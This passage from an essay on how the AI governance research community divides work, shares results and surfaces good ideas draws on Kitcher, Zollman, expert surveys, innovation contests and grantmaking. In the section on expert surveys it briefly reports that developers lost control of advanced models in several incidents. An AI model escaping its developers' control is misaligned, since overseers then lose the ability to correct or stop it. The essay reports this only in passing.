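3. Until they succeed, nobody knows which policies to want, and policies adopted too early are hard to reverse.
4. So most recruits, including extremely talented ones, cannot contribute directly yet. They should build up their skills, seek influential positions, especially in government, and be ready to act at short notice.

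Whether governments should restrict the publication of AI research is a tangled question, because the answer depends on whether AI improves gradually or suddenly and on how many countries are close to the lead. Someone good at disentangling might set out four scenarios and explain what would have to be true for a restriction to help in each. An economist could then study one scenario and a lawyer another, though neither could have drawn up the list. This is why Flynn thought that a little progress in disentangling could create work for dozens or hundreds of other people.

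He wanted a large community in reserve, because he feared that the time for action might be short when it came. He made exceptions for experienced managers and for people with certain expertise, such as knowledge of Chinese politics, whom the field needed immediately. He also thought three or four recommendations to governments were already safe to make, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

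The second premise fits poorly with the conclusion. Flynn described the talent for disentangling as rare, only loosely related to other abilities, and very hard to spot in advance except by past success. If he is right, the field should find more of it by letting many people try. Suppose one recruit in 200 has the talent. If 100 people try, probably none of them will have it, whereas 1,000 people would include about five on average who do. Flynn invited readers to attempt a question and send him the result. But he had just told them that brilliant people had failed, and one reader replied that this almost guaranteed that few would follow up on the invitation.

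Other readers disputed the third premise. They argued that nobody can foresee every flaw in a policy, so it may be better to start with something modest, watch what happens and correct it. Waiting also has drawbacks, because less careful people will write the rules in the meantime, and latecomers have less influence over how officials think about the subject.

The strength of this objection depends on how easily a government can undo a mistake. In a made-up case, a rule adopted now has a 60% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 points of harm, so it is worth 2 points on average. Waiting three years would raise the chance of choosing well to 80%, but there is a 50% chance that somebody else will have settled the matter by then, so waiting is worth 3 points. But if the legislature could repeal a bad rule after only 2 points of harm, acting now would be worth 5.2. An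 expiry date written into the rule could make the same difference. Flynn's premise is much more convincing for an arms race, which has no expiry date.

A reader with experience of medicine made the more basic objection that AI governance may need people who have worked inside governments and companies more than it needs people with a gift for concepts. The reader argued that if ten clever outsiders came up with tidy hypotheses about how the medical establishment works, someone who had spent years in it could refute them within minutes, and that governments and companies are complicated in the same way. This objection undermines Flynn's diagnosis but not his career advice, since he told most people to work in such institutions.

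His post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so it records what Flynn thought in 2017, not what he thinks today. Later events have weakened the third premise more than the others. From 2023, governments set up AI institutes and regulators before the disentangling was finished. Experts also agreed on more recommendations than the three or four that Flynn had considered safe in 2017. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports that in 2023, 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society overwhelmingly supported many specific practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits.

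Yet the first premise has held up fairly well. In late 2022, after five years of disentangling, researchers still considered a lack of strategic clarity one of the field's main bottlenecks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait until the questions are clear, because the decisions have to be made either way.

### How to divide ten research groups

Once a community has some workable agendas, it has to decide how many people to put on each. Putting everyone on the best one can be a mistake, even if everybody agrees on which is best. Kitcher (1990) explains why in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, using the example of chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. Each chemist sensibly picks the method more likely to succeed, so nobody tries the other one, even though it is the only one that works.

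Suppose that ten governance research groups can choose between two agendas, and that *n* groups working on an agenda give it these chances of success:

- first agenda: 0.6(1 − 0.7^*n*)
- second agenda: 0.4(1 − 0.7^*n*)

The 0.6 is the chance that the first agenda can work at all, however many people join it. If it can, each group has a 30% chance of making it work, so 0.7^*n* is the chance that all *n* groups fail. The second agenda is the same except that it has a 40% chance of being workable. The numbers are illustrative, and the table assumes that the two agendas succeed or fail independently.

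| Groups on first and second agenda | First succeeds | Second succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 58.3% | 0% | 58.3% |
| 9 and 1 | 57.6% | 12.0% | 62.7% |
| 8 and 2 | 56.5% | 20.4% | 65.4% |
| 7 and 3 | 55.1% | 26.3% | 66.9% |
| 6 and 4 | 52.9% | 30.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 and 5 | 49.9% | 33.3% | 66.6% |

If all ten groups work on the first agenda, the chance of success is 58%. If they split six-four between the two agendas, it is 67%. The tenth group adds less than one percentage point on the first agenda but would have a 12% chance of success working alone on the second. Moving only that group captures about half of the possible gain, and any split from five-five to seven-three is nearly as good as the best one.

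The size of the community matters more. With three groups or fewer, all of them should work on the first agenda, and dividing is worthwhile only with four or more. In this example, a larger community gains little from growing further unless its groups divide between agendas. Doubling from ten groups to twenty raises the chance of success by less than two percentage points if every group works on the first agenda, but from 67% to 75% if the groups divide well both before and after.

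The benefit of dividing people between agendas also depends on whether the agendas fail for different reasons. Kitcher simplifies his algebra by assuming that at most one method can succeed, and on that assumption the six-four split would have an 83% chance of success. If the second agenda can work only when the first can, the same split gives about 57%, slightly worse than putting everyone on the first. This case is probably common in AI governance. For example, a licensing scheme and a new liability law both fail if the legislature won't pass anything. Pairing either one with voluntary standards that insurers demand from AI companies would be a better hedge.

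Kitcher then considers whether a community could reach a good division without anyone directing it, and suggests that ambition might be enough. Suppose credit for a successful agenda goes to one of the groups working on it, chosen at random. With all ten groups on the first agenda, each has a 5.8% chance of credit, while a group that switches has a 12% chance. Groups keep leaving until seven remain, when switching would no longer improve a group's chance. Seven and three is almost the best division, and the groups reach it by each trying to improve its own chance of credit.

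Ambition probably does not work this well in AI governance. Kitcher's scientists win their prize when they turn out to be right. A governance group needs a grant long before that, and it usually gets one by persuading a funder that its agenda is promising. If the main funders all prefer the first agenda, a group that switches to the second may lose its income. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good distribution depends on institutions as well as on an invisible hand of this sort. In a field with few funders, those funders strongly influence how people divide between agendas, whether or not they mean to.

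Agendas that need a critical mass of people pose a further difficulty. A scheme for inspecting data centres might need engineers to design the checks, lawyers to secure access and former inspectors to say what is practical, and be worth almost nothing without all three. One person who switches to it achieves little, so nobody switches. Kitcher's solution is the laboratory director, who can move a whole team at once. Field-builders therefore have a reason to sometimes found a six-person institute on a neglected agenda, instead of placing six fellows one at a time with mentors who already have their own agendas.

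### When it helps to talk less

Kitcher assumes that researchers know each approach's odds of success. In practice they have to discover those odds, partly by learning from one another. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Kevin Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

His simulation can be pictured as a group of doctors choosing between two treatments. The old one works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better. The doctors then update their opinions using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and the next round begins.

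If every doctor wrongly comes to favour the old treatment, nobody collects more data on the new one and the mistake is permanent. When all the doctors see all the results, one unlucky run with the new treatment can persuade them all to abandon it at once. When they are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, the bad news spreads slowly, and someone on the far side is still testing the new treatment when better results come in. Something similar seems to have happened with stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 persuaded researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the bacterial explanation did not recover until the 1980s.

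Later work shows that Zollman's result needs rather special conditions, so it does not show that a growing community should generally keep its parts separate. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulation with other numbers (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). With ten doctors, the advantage of the ring fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank when the community was larger or when each doctor treated more patients per round. With 100 doctors, the fully connected community reached the truth 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring reached it 100% of the time but took 1,977.

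So talking less helps only when a few people are comparing nearly equal options with little data. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is odd to respond to a shortage of data by withholding what there is. They would rather have some stubborn or curious researchers keep testing the less popular option, or require stronger evidence before anyone drops it. However, Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited information or stubbornness, in the form of extreme opinions, can keep a community's options open, but that its members never agree when the two are combined.

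It is hard to say where AI governance falls. The community has hundreds of members, but perhaps ten work seriously on any one question, and their evidence is often a handful of historical cases. That sounds like the narrow range in which separation helps. But Zollman's model leaves out the main difficulty, which is that nobody finds out each year whether a policy has made catastrophe less likely. In the model, doctors learn every round how many patients recovered. Delay is also much more harmful in a field whose subject may change beyond recognition within a few years.

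That speed of change is another reason to keep pursuing several options. In *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil model people learning about an environment that can change. If everyone does what is currently best, nobody is in a position to notice that something else has become better. Fast communication makes this more likely because people find the current best option sooner. For example, a community that had put everyone on rules for training very large models would be slow to notice if much smaller models became dangerous.

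Occasional contact may work better than either isolation or constant contact. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups whose members saw each other's solutions only every third round explored more than groups whose members always saw them, and still copied good solutions when someone found them. Zollman's overview of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), reports several experiments showing that limiting information can improve a group's performance. It adds that variety helps mainly with difficult problems, because people solve easy ones on their own. Research groups could apply this with little effort by working separately for a few months and then comparing drafts, as long as nobody posts every half-formed idea in between.

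### Asking experts what matters most

Several organisations have tried to set priorities more directly, by asking experts. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) is the most ambitious attempt in governance, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In October and November 2022, MichaelA and MaxRa sent questions to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. They asked respondents for their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity might safely get through the development of very powerful AI, and how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. These goals are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but less specific than a particular project.

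The think tank Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* has a good design for prioritisation, because the same people judged the same list. Nearly half of those invited took part, which is high for a survey of this kind. But it closed in the month ChatGPT appeared, and its respondents all belonged to one part of the field. Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the results on request, under a policy on sharing them. It expected to approve every request, but newcomers have to know the survey exists before they can ask, so the degree of agreement it found has had little chance to guide them.

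*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from IAPS, is public and much more detailed, but it deliberately covers only technical research, not governance. It listed 105 research areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in those areas; 53 responded. They rated areas from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The two average ratings were multiplied to give each area a "promise" score.

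The study of how new abilities emerge as models get larger scored highest, at 21.25. Six of the top ten areas were tests for dangerous capabilities. But only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3 instead, its score would have fallen to about 18.4, below the other four areas in the top five. On average, each area received about five ratings. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional.

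Respondents rated only areas they knew well, which makes each rating better informed but makes it hard to compare areas. More respondents would not fix this. People who have spent years on a subject usually think it important, so an area that attracts enthusiasts will be rated above one that attracts sceptics, even if the sceptics' subject matters more. For the same reason, it is not very reassuring that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, since they may all have wanted to fund different things. People who know two areas well could compare them directly, but there are fewer of these people.

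The $10 million budget and two-year limit also shape the ranking. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including the security of AI companies' supply chains and methods for finding information that a model has learned but that does not appear in its answers. A funder with more money and time might reasonably start with those. The list is meant for a medium-sized funder, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a general ranking of the community's priorities. The survey has already had some use beyond that audience, since IAPS cited it when recommending goals for the US government's 2025 plan for AI research.

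Schuett and colleagues' survey of governance practices has the opposite weakness. Its respondents agreed about a great deal, but someone can agree that a company should do thirty things without having a view on which should come first. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* orders AI risks by how much they concern experts. Such rankings don't show where the next person would do the most good, because the most worrying risk may be one that nobody has a good way of reducing.

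No newer survey of research priorities in governance seems to have replaced the one from 2022. The closest, *AI and the Future of National Security*, covers risks and reports the views of 111 national security experts, from a project that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) began in October 2025. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, many respondents had already revised their predictions by the time the findings came out, and developers had lost control of advanced models in several incidents after the survey closed. A ranking that takes a year to produce may be out of date by the time it is published. A short survey of the same people every few months would probably be more useful than a long one every few years, even if each round were cruder.

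### Duplication that wastes work and duplication that checks it

Coordination usually means avoiding duplication, and some duplication is wasteful. If four fellows each spend a month summarising the same law without knowing about the others, the field loses three months of work. A public list of current projects would prevent most of this. Topical meetings also help. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, argues that very broad conferences divide attention among too many topics, and that holding narrower ones alongside them would reduce duplicated effort. Narrower conferences would make it easier for people in one area to divide its work, though somebody would still have to judge how much effort each area deserves.

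Repeating an analysis is worth the effort when an important decision depends on it. Suppose a treaty will rely on an estimate of how many chips a country could hide, and a careful team has a 20% chance of getting it badly wrong. If a second team works independently, the chance that both are badly wrong is 4%, and if they disagree, everyone knows to look again. The team that produced the first image of a black hole divided into four groups, which used different methods and did not communicate until they were ready to compare pictures.

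A second team protects against the first team's mistakes only if it works independently. Two teams that use the same spreadsheet, or ask the same engineer, will make the same mistake. A coordinator who finds two teams working on the same question should check what data and methods they use before asking one to stop. If these are the same, one team is probably wasting its time, but if they differ, it may be better to keep the teams apart until both have finished.

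### A common agenda and deference

A common agenda saves newcomers from working out the whole field for themselves. They know less than people who have thought about AI governance for years, and will usually choose better projects by taking those people's advice. But deferring can harm the community even when it helps the newcomer, because a person who defers adds no information about which agenda is best.

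Zollman describes how this goes wrong in what economists call an information cascade. Suppose newcomers choose between two agendas one after another. Each has studied the question alone, has a 70% chance of judging correctly which agenda is better, and can see what earlier arrivals chose but not why. If the first two choose the same agenda, the third should follow them even if she judged the other one better, because two judgements outweigh one. The fourth knows that the third would have followed regardless, so he has only the same two choices to learn from and follows too, as does everyone after him.

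The first two people are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If they differ, the next two decide in the same way, so the community settles on the worse agenda in about 16% of cases. If eleven people judged independently and then voted, the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time, and with 101 people it would almost never be wrong. In the cascade, the error rate stays at about 16% whether ten people follow or a thousand. People late in the line may feel sure because so many others agree with them, even though the consensus rests on two opinions.

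This is a problem for anyone who expects a larger community to make better decisions. It is also a problem for surveys if the experts formed their views by reading the same few people. Zollman also discusses models in which people repeatedly adjust their views towards those of their contacts. In these models, the views of the best-connected people are counted several times, and two experiments have confirmed that a group's estimates lean towards those people's first guesses. In AI governance, the best-connected people include grantmakers, whose opinions also affect who gets paid.

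That need not be bad, because in the same models a group does best when its most reliable members have the most connections. A grantmaker who reads hundreds of proposals may well know better than anyone which ideas have already failed. But reading proposals may not teach them how a ministry will behave when it has to enforce a rule against a powerful company. Newcomers therefore have good reason to defer to grantmakers about which ideas have failed, but a newcomer who has worked in a ministry should probably trust their own judgement about how ministries behave.

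People can also easily keep their own judgement. Everyone can write down a ranking and their reasons before hearing what the senior people think in a meeting on priorities. Those who later change their minds can say whether an argument persuaded them or only the number of people who disagreed. In a cascade, information is lost because people see only each other's choices, so recording the reasons recovers much of it.

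Accepting the majority's view about which agenda is best also doesn't oblige anyone to work on it. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and argues that it can make sense to pursue one that looks inferior when enough other people are working on the better one. A newcomer could agree that the first of the two agendas in the table is more promising and still join the second, because nine groups already work on the first. Most of the benefit would go to the community, while the newcomer would be more likely to have nothing to show for three years' work. Zollman notes that such exploration is a public good, and that people left to themselves tend to provide too little of it. Funders who want it will have to support it, for instance by offering longer grants for unpopular agendas and judging grantees on how well they tested the idea, even if the idea fails.

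## Finding the best ideas among many

A community that encourages people to pursue unpopular agendas will collect more unusual ideas, most of them bad. Surfacing means finding the most valuable ideas and bringing them to people who can act on them. Corfield's case for opening depended on surfacing, because he expected nearly every public submission to be useless but hoped that one might change the field.

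### How much a larger pool helps

If the quality of ideas about AI governance follows a bell curve, about one idea in 6 is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and one in 44 is more than two. The best of 10 ideas would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 would be 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 would be 3.24 above, so each tenfold increase in the pool adds less than the one before.

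Somebody still has to recognise the best idea. Let *r* be the correlation between judges' scores and true quality, so that perfect judges have an *r* of 1 and useless ones an *r* of 0. A high score is partly luck, so an idea's expected quality is only *r* times its score, if both are in standard deviations. When judges pick the idea with the highest score out of *n*,

expected quality of their choice = *r* × expected best of *n*.

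Judges with an accuracy of 0.5 who choose from 1,000 ideas will, on average, pick one that is 1.62 standard deviations better than the average idea (0.5 × 3.24). Judges with an accuracy of 0.8 reach 2.01 with only 100 ideas. The weaker judges would need nearly 20,000 ideas to match them.

Accuracy also depends on the number of ideas, because people have limited time to read. The illustrative numbers in the table are for a community whose experts can do 1,000 readings in total, where one reading has an accuracy of 0.5 and readers make mistakes independently of each other.

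| Ideas collected | Readings of each | Accuracy | Expected quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.63 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.88 | 2.20 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.93 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.52 |

With 1,000 expert readings available, the community does best with about 100 ideas if it reads them in a single round. It does better with two rounds. If the experts read 500 ideas once each and then read the top 50 another ten times each, they choose an idea at about 2.6.

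Ten readers help much less in finding the best idea if they think alike. Suppose ten people rate each of 100 ideas, quality and errors are normally distributed, and each reader's error variance is three times the variance in quality. If the readers' errors are independent, the top-rated idea will on average be 2.20 standard deviations better than the mean idea. If half of each reader's error variance is common to all of them, that falls to 1.54. A community may therefore gain more from varied judges than from additional contributors.

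### Lower averages and rare breakthroughs

The people who know a subject best are often already working on it, so an open call may attract ideas that are worse on average. Suppose experienced researchers have 100 ideas, and an open call adds 900 from newcomers that are one standard deviation worse on average. The expected quality of the best idea then rises from 2.51 to only 2.61 standard deviations above the experienced researchers' average. It would rise to 3.24 if the newcomers' ideas were just as good on average.

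Adding newcomers' ideas to the pool may make the idea that judges choose worse. Judges whose accuracy within each group is 0.5, and who ignore who wrote what, would choose an idea at 0.93 from the combined pool, compared with 1.25 from the researchers' ideas alone, because the 900 extra ideas give mediocre proposals more chances to get a lucky score. Judges with an accuracy of 0.8 do about equally well either way. The weaker judges could avoid this by marking down newcomers' ideas, but they would then choose a newcomer's idea in only about 1% of calls, so there would be little point in inviting newcomers.

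If the value of ideas followed a bell curve, the best idea in a large pool would not be much better than other good ones. But the distribution may have a heavy tail, with a few ideas worth vastly more than the rest. Suppose the chance that an idea is worth at least *x* points is 1/*x*², so that every idea is worth at least 1 point, one in 100 is worth at least 10, and one in 10,000 is worth at least 100. The best of 10 ideas is then worth 5.7 points on average, the best of 100 is worth 17.7, and the best of 1,000 is worth 56. If a filter lost half of the 1,000 ideas at random, the best one left would still be worth about 40 on average.

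If ideas about AI governance are like this, Corfield's hope was reasonable even with mediocre judges, as long as they miss good ideas at random. It was not reasonable if most exceptional ideas are unfamiliar and judges reject unfamiliar ideas. Nobody has measured how much ideas in AI governance vary in value, but there is evidence from other fields about how people filter ideas.

### Open contests with testable answers

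InnoCentive is a website where companies offer prizes for solving scientific problems, most of which their own laboratories have failed to solve. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examines 166 of these problems, which 26 companies had opened to as many as 80,000 registered scientists. On average, 241 people read the details of a problem and ten submitted a solution. The companies declared 49 of the problems (29.5%) solved.

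Solved problems attracted 16.8 submissions on average, compared with 7.0 for unsolved ones. This is consistent with more attempts making success more likely, though easier problems would also attract more submissions.

Jeppesen and Lakhani also surveyed people who had submitted solutions, and 320 gave complete answers. Those who rated a problem as further from their own expertise were more likely to have won. The effect was small. Each step on a seven-point scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, and the margin of error just about includes zero.

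They report a much larger effect for women, whom they treat as outsiders to the scientific establishment. After statistical adjustments, women who submitted a solution had a 23.4% higher probability of winning. But this estimate rests on seven women among the 39 winners who answered the survey. Among everyone who submitted a solution, 9 of 113 women (8.0%) and 50 of 880 men (5.7%) won, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

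The outsiders in this study also had much more specialised knowledge than ordinary members of the public. Of the people surveyed, 65% had doctorates, and nearly three-quarters of the winners had adapted an existing solution, either their own or someone else's. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve what a company had taken for a chemistry problem. Lena, the labour lawyer who knows how airlines protect employees who report faults, would be an outsider of this kind in AI governance.

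Companies that used InnoCentive had a great advantage over anyone judging ideas in AI governance, because they could usually check whether a solution worked. If a company needs a substance that keeps an enzyme stable, its chemists can try the winning candidate, whereas no one can run a similar trial of an AI treaty before states sign it. A test can also show that a confident expert is wrong. When Britain offered a prize in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea, its main scientific adviser, Isaac Newton, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock, which a ship could carry on a trial voyage.

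Larger contests can also make people try less hard. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 contests on 645 problems at TopCoder, where programmers had 75 minutes to solve a set of three. Entrants competed mainly against the others in their virtual room, which held up to 20 people. Some rooms had fewer, partly because entrants failed to turn up, so the study compared results on the same problem with more and fewer rivals. Each additional competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, when a typical score was 300, probably because everyone had a smaller chance of winning.

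Each additional competitor lowered the best score in the room by about 5.5 points when a problem needed only one kind of knowledge, such as geometry, but raised it by about 2.2 points when a problem needed several kinds. The 2.2-point increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates behind it, but the difference between the two types of problem is clearer.

The TopCoder results modestly support inviting more people to work on AI governance, because questions in the field usually need several kinds of knowledge. But 99% of the contest rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors, so the results are weak evidence about a contest with 2,000. Software also did most of the scoring, so additional entries took up hardly any of the judges' time.

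### How crowded organisations and fields treat unfamiliar ideas

When people have to read suggestions themselves, the number they receive seems to affect which ones they choose. Piezunka and Dahlander, in *Distant search, narrow attention*, examined more than 900 organisations that had asked outsiders for suggestions and received over 100,000 between them. Organisations ask outsiders partly to get ideas that nobody inside would have had, but the more suggestions an organisation received, the more it favoured those close to what it already knew. ESMT Berlin's *Companies failing to tap full potential of crowdsourcing* attributes this to people with too much to read filtering more simply, by looking for what they recognise. Henrich Greve, who writes about research on organisations, concludes that an unfamiliar idea has to be "truly exceptional" to succeed in a crowd.

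Choosing a familiar suggestion can be reasonable, because an organisation is more likely to know how to carry it out. The result shows which suggestions organisations preferred, but it is harder to know what they would have gained from the others. Still, an organisation that mainly wants familiar ideas could do without an open call.

Large scientific fields show a similar pattern. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changed less. New papers rarely became highly cited and were less likely to disrupt existing work. The proposed explanation, according to Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021), is that researchers faced with too many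 papers compare each one with established ideas instead of judging it on its merits.

A field's age, rather than its size, may explain why its canon is fixed. A young field may try many approaches before it settles on a few fruitful ones, which then attract more people. In that case, the fixed canon would have caused the growth. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot rule this out. A field might also keep citing the same papers because they are right.

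The AI governance community may already have reason to worry, even though it is tiny compared with the largest of these fields. In the Reddit forums that Lin and colleagues studied, members' attention became concentrated on a smaller share of posts, and this happened fastest while a forum was still small.

### Votes and editors

Forums such as LessWrong and the EA Forum use votes to sort new ideas. Voting is quick, costs almost nothing and allows posts by unknown authors to get noticed. But it favours posts that many readers can appreciate in a few minutes, such as those that are clearly written, topical or in support of a conclusion readers already like. A difficult argument that only ten people can follow will probably get no more than ten votes, even if all ten think it is brilliant.

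Early votes can also decide which posts later readers see. Suppose a forum gets 10 good posts and 90 poor ones in a week, and 70% of voters would vote up a good post while 40% would vote up a poor one. If the forum keeps showing only the posts that most of the first three voters liked, it will keep about 8 good posts and 32 poor ones, and lose the other two good posts. Waiting for 15 votes on each post would keep nine or ten good posts and about 19 poor ones, but would require 1,500 votes instead of 300.

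Voters who copy one another make scores even less informative. In an extreme case, each new reader votes a post up with a probability equal to its share of upvotes so far. If the post begins with one upvote and one downvote, its eventual share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, regardless of its quality. Real readers also use their own judgement. A forum can encourage independent judgement by hiding scores for the first day or two and showing new posts in random order, though readers who rely on scores would waste more time on bad posts.

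Editors can feature some of the good posts that voters missed. They can also help an author separate a good idea from the weak pages around it, which voting can't do. But editors have limited time and favor work that suits their own taste. An editor with 50 new posts to read is likely to start with the authors they know.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

Research organisations find ideas partly by choosing people. MATS distinguishes three roles. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, connectors create new agendas, and amplifiers manage projects and extend other people's work.

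The technical organisations that Teichman interviewed for MATS mostly wanted iterators. This makes sense for each employer, since most organisations start with one connector's agenda and need other people to carry it out. But a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the day-to-day experiments. This forecast deserves some caution, because Teichman told a reader that he had not formally checked how well MATS's 2024 report on talent needs had held up.

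Connectors matter most for breakthroughs and are the hardest to select. Reviewers can judge an iterator's work by the standards of an established agenda, but a new agenda may have no such standards. A connector's early draft can look to a busy reviewer much like the work of a confused beginner. MATS's report describes research taste, the ability to spot promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop. A field that hires only iterators may have very few people who can recognise a good new idea, even if it has many who can test one.

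Some organisations suggested replacing three-month fellowships with four-week work trials when the aim is only to decide whom to hire, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. If a fellowship assesses 20 people with an accuracy of 0.8 and a work trial assesses 90, the work trial finds a better top candidate only if its accuracy stays above about 0.6. That accuracy may be possible for iterators, who can show their speed in a month, but judging a new agenda usually takes longer.

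Amplifiers do the second half of surfacing by bringing an idea to someone who can use it. A researcher might design an excellent system for reporting AI accidents that no official ever reads about. An amplifier would know which agency could adopt it and when that agency next revises its rules, and could condense a sixty-page proposal to two pages. Teichman found growing demand for amplifiers, especially in governance and policy. Amplifiers tend to select ideas that are feasible now, so they may ignore a proposal that will become feasible only after a crisis.

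Research managers can help good ideas advance within an organisation. They see many drafts, so they can notice when two colleagues each have half of the same idea, or when a project has stalled. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, they are particularly hard to find. People who hire them disagree about whether an experienced manager from another field could learn enough about AI safety within weeks. Managers are limited as a filter because they see only the ideas of people the organisation has already admitted. If their employer judges them by the number of finished reports, they will also prefer projects that are sure to be finished.

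### Grantmakers

Grantmakers decide which ideas receive money, so they have more influence than any editor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell says they have so little time that they often miss promising opportunities.

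Grantmakers select projects that fit a funder's view of what would reduce risk, proposed by people who seem able to carry them out. This can fail even when each grantmaker judges well. The review estimates that Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and reports that its position prevents it from funding whole groups of projects. People with good ideas in those groups have to find one of the few other funders, even if the grantmaker who reads their proposal likes it.

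Critics also complain that grantmakers in AI governance have little direct experience of advocacy. One grantmaker, who had entered the job early in their career, told the review's author that this is because experienced people are usually more useful in other roles, and those from outside the community may not share its aims. The grantmaker also said that people learn less from advocacy than they expect, because its results are slow and hard to interpret, and experienced advocates often disagree about what worked.

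The argument about slow results is only partly convincing. Advocates may not learn whether a law reduced the risk of catastrophe, but they do learn whether a bill can get through a committee and which promises legislators keep. A grantmaker without that knowledge could get it by paying former officials to review proposals, which would cost much less than hiring them as full-time grantmakers.

Hiring more grantmakers would help, and some funders have done so quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. Faster growth might reduce the quality of their decisions, though the review presents this as a guess. If new grantmakers learn from existing ones which ideas look promising, hiring will also add fewer independent judgements than it adds people.

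### Prizes and incubators

Prize contests, such as those Open Philanthropy has run for essays on AI risk, pay for a piece of work instead of a person's record, so they are more open to unknown people than grants are. They select for a complete and persuasive answer to a question the sponsor has already chosen, which makes them a poor way to find out that the sponsor is asking the wrong question. If judges can't test the entries, contestants also have a reason to guess what the judges believe and write accordingly.

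Contests also take up the time of people who don't win. In Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey, non-winners had spent an average of 33 hours on their submissions. A well-paid engineer may not mind, but a contest that asks for so much unpaid work will lose some of the people it was meant to attract. Small payments for every shortlisted entry would reduce the problem.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found that a range of design policies could change tournament results by economically significant amounts, and noted that sponsors may have different objectives. A foundation that wants one exceptional proposal might admit many entrants and pay one large prize, while one that wants many competent reports may do better with smaller groups. Prizes suit AI governance best when there is something to test. For example, a sponsor could ask for a way to detect hidden data centres and then pay a second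 team to try to evade it.

Incubators, such as Catalyze Impact and Halcyon Futures, help people turn an idea into an organisation. They select for the ability to build something as well as think of it. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that applicants usually need credibility to get in, and that they earn it mainly through research fellowships and jobs, which filter out people without research skills. Incubators therefore tend to turn researchers into leaders, although skill at research is weak evidence of skill at management. It is unclear whether the field has too few founders. The review found no solid data, and guesses that the field gains a few dozen new organisations a year at most, of which perhaps a few have much effect.

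### The shortage of generalists

Much of this work needs generalists, who run operations, programmes, recruitment and field-building. They organise contests, chase reviewers and introduce unknown authors to the right officials. Organisations say they struggle to fill these jobs, however many people apply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organisations usually want people who are both experienced and committed to the field's aims, but mostly find committed juniors and experienced people who don't share those aims.

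The review traces the shortage largely to how people enter the field. Fellowships give newcomers contacts and a way to prove their commitment, but there are few for generalists, so personal connections are their most promising way in. Organisers of university AI safety groups would be natural recruits, but most want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs pay better. Leading an organisation is also riskier than research, often without more money or status.

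Some jobs are harder than others to fill from outside the field. An accountant or lawyer can usually do the work without knowing much about AI safety, but someone who chooses speakers, matches fellows with mentors or advises donors needs to know which ideas have already failed and whose judgement to trust on a given subject.

The shortage may also come from looking in too few places. The review claims that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside the AI safety community, apart from the organisers of effective altruism groups. When a reader questioned this, the review's author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common professional community and their job titles rarely mention field-building. Another reader found the claim astounding, noting that the environmental, labour, religious and health movements have done such work for decades.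 The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, has chapters in every state.

The critics have the stronger argument here. A recruiter could easily find chapter directors, union organisers and campaign managers by job title, but these people would still need time to learn which ideas about AI are promising. They might start by running a contest or conference, where their experience is immediately useful, and judge proposals later.

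### Whether gatekeepers restore the old narrowness

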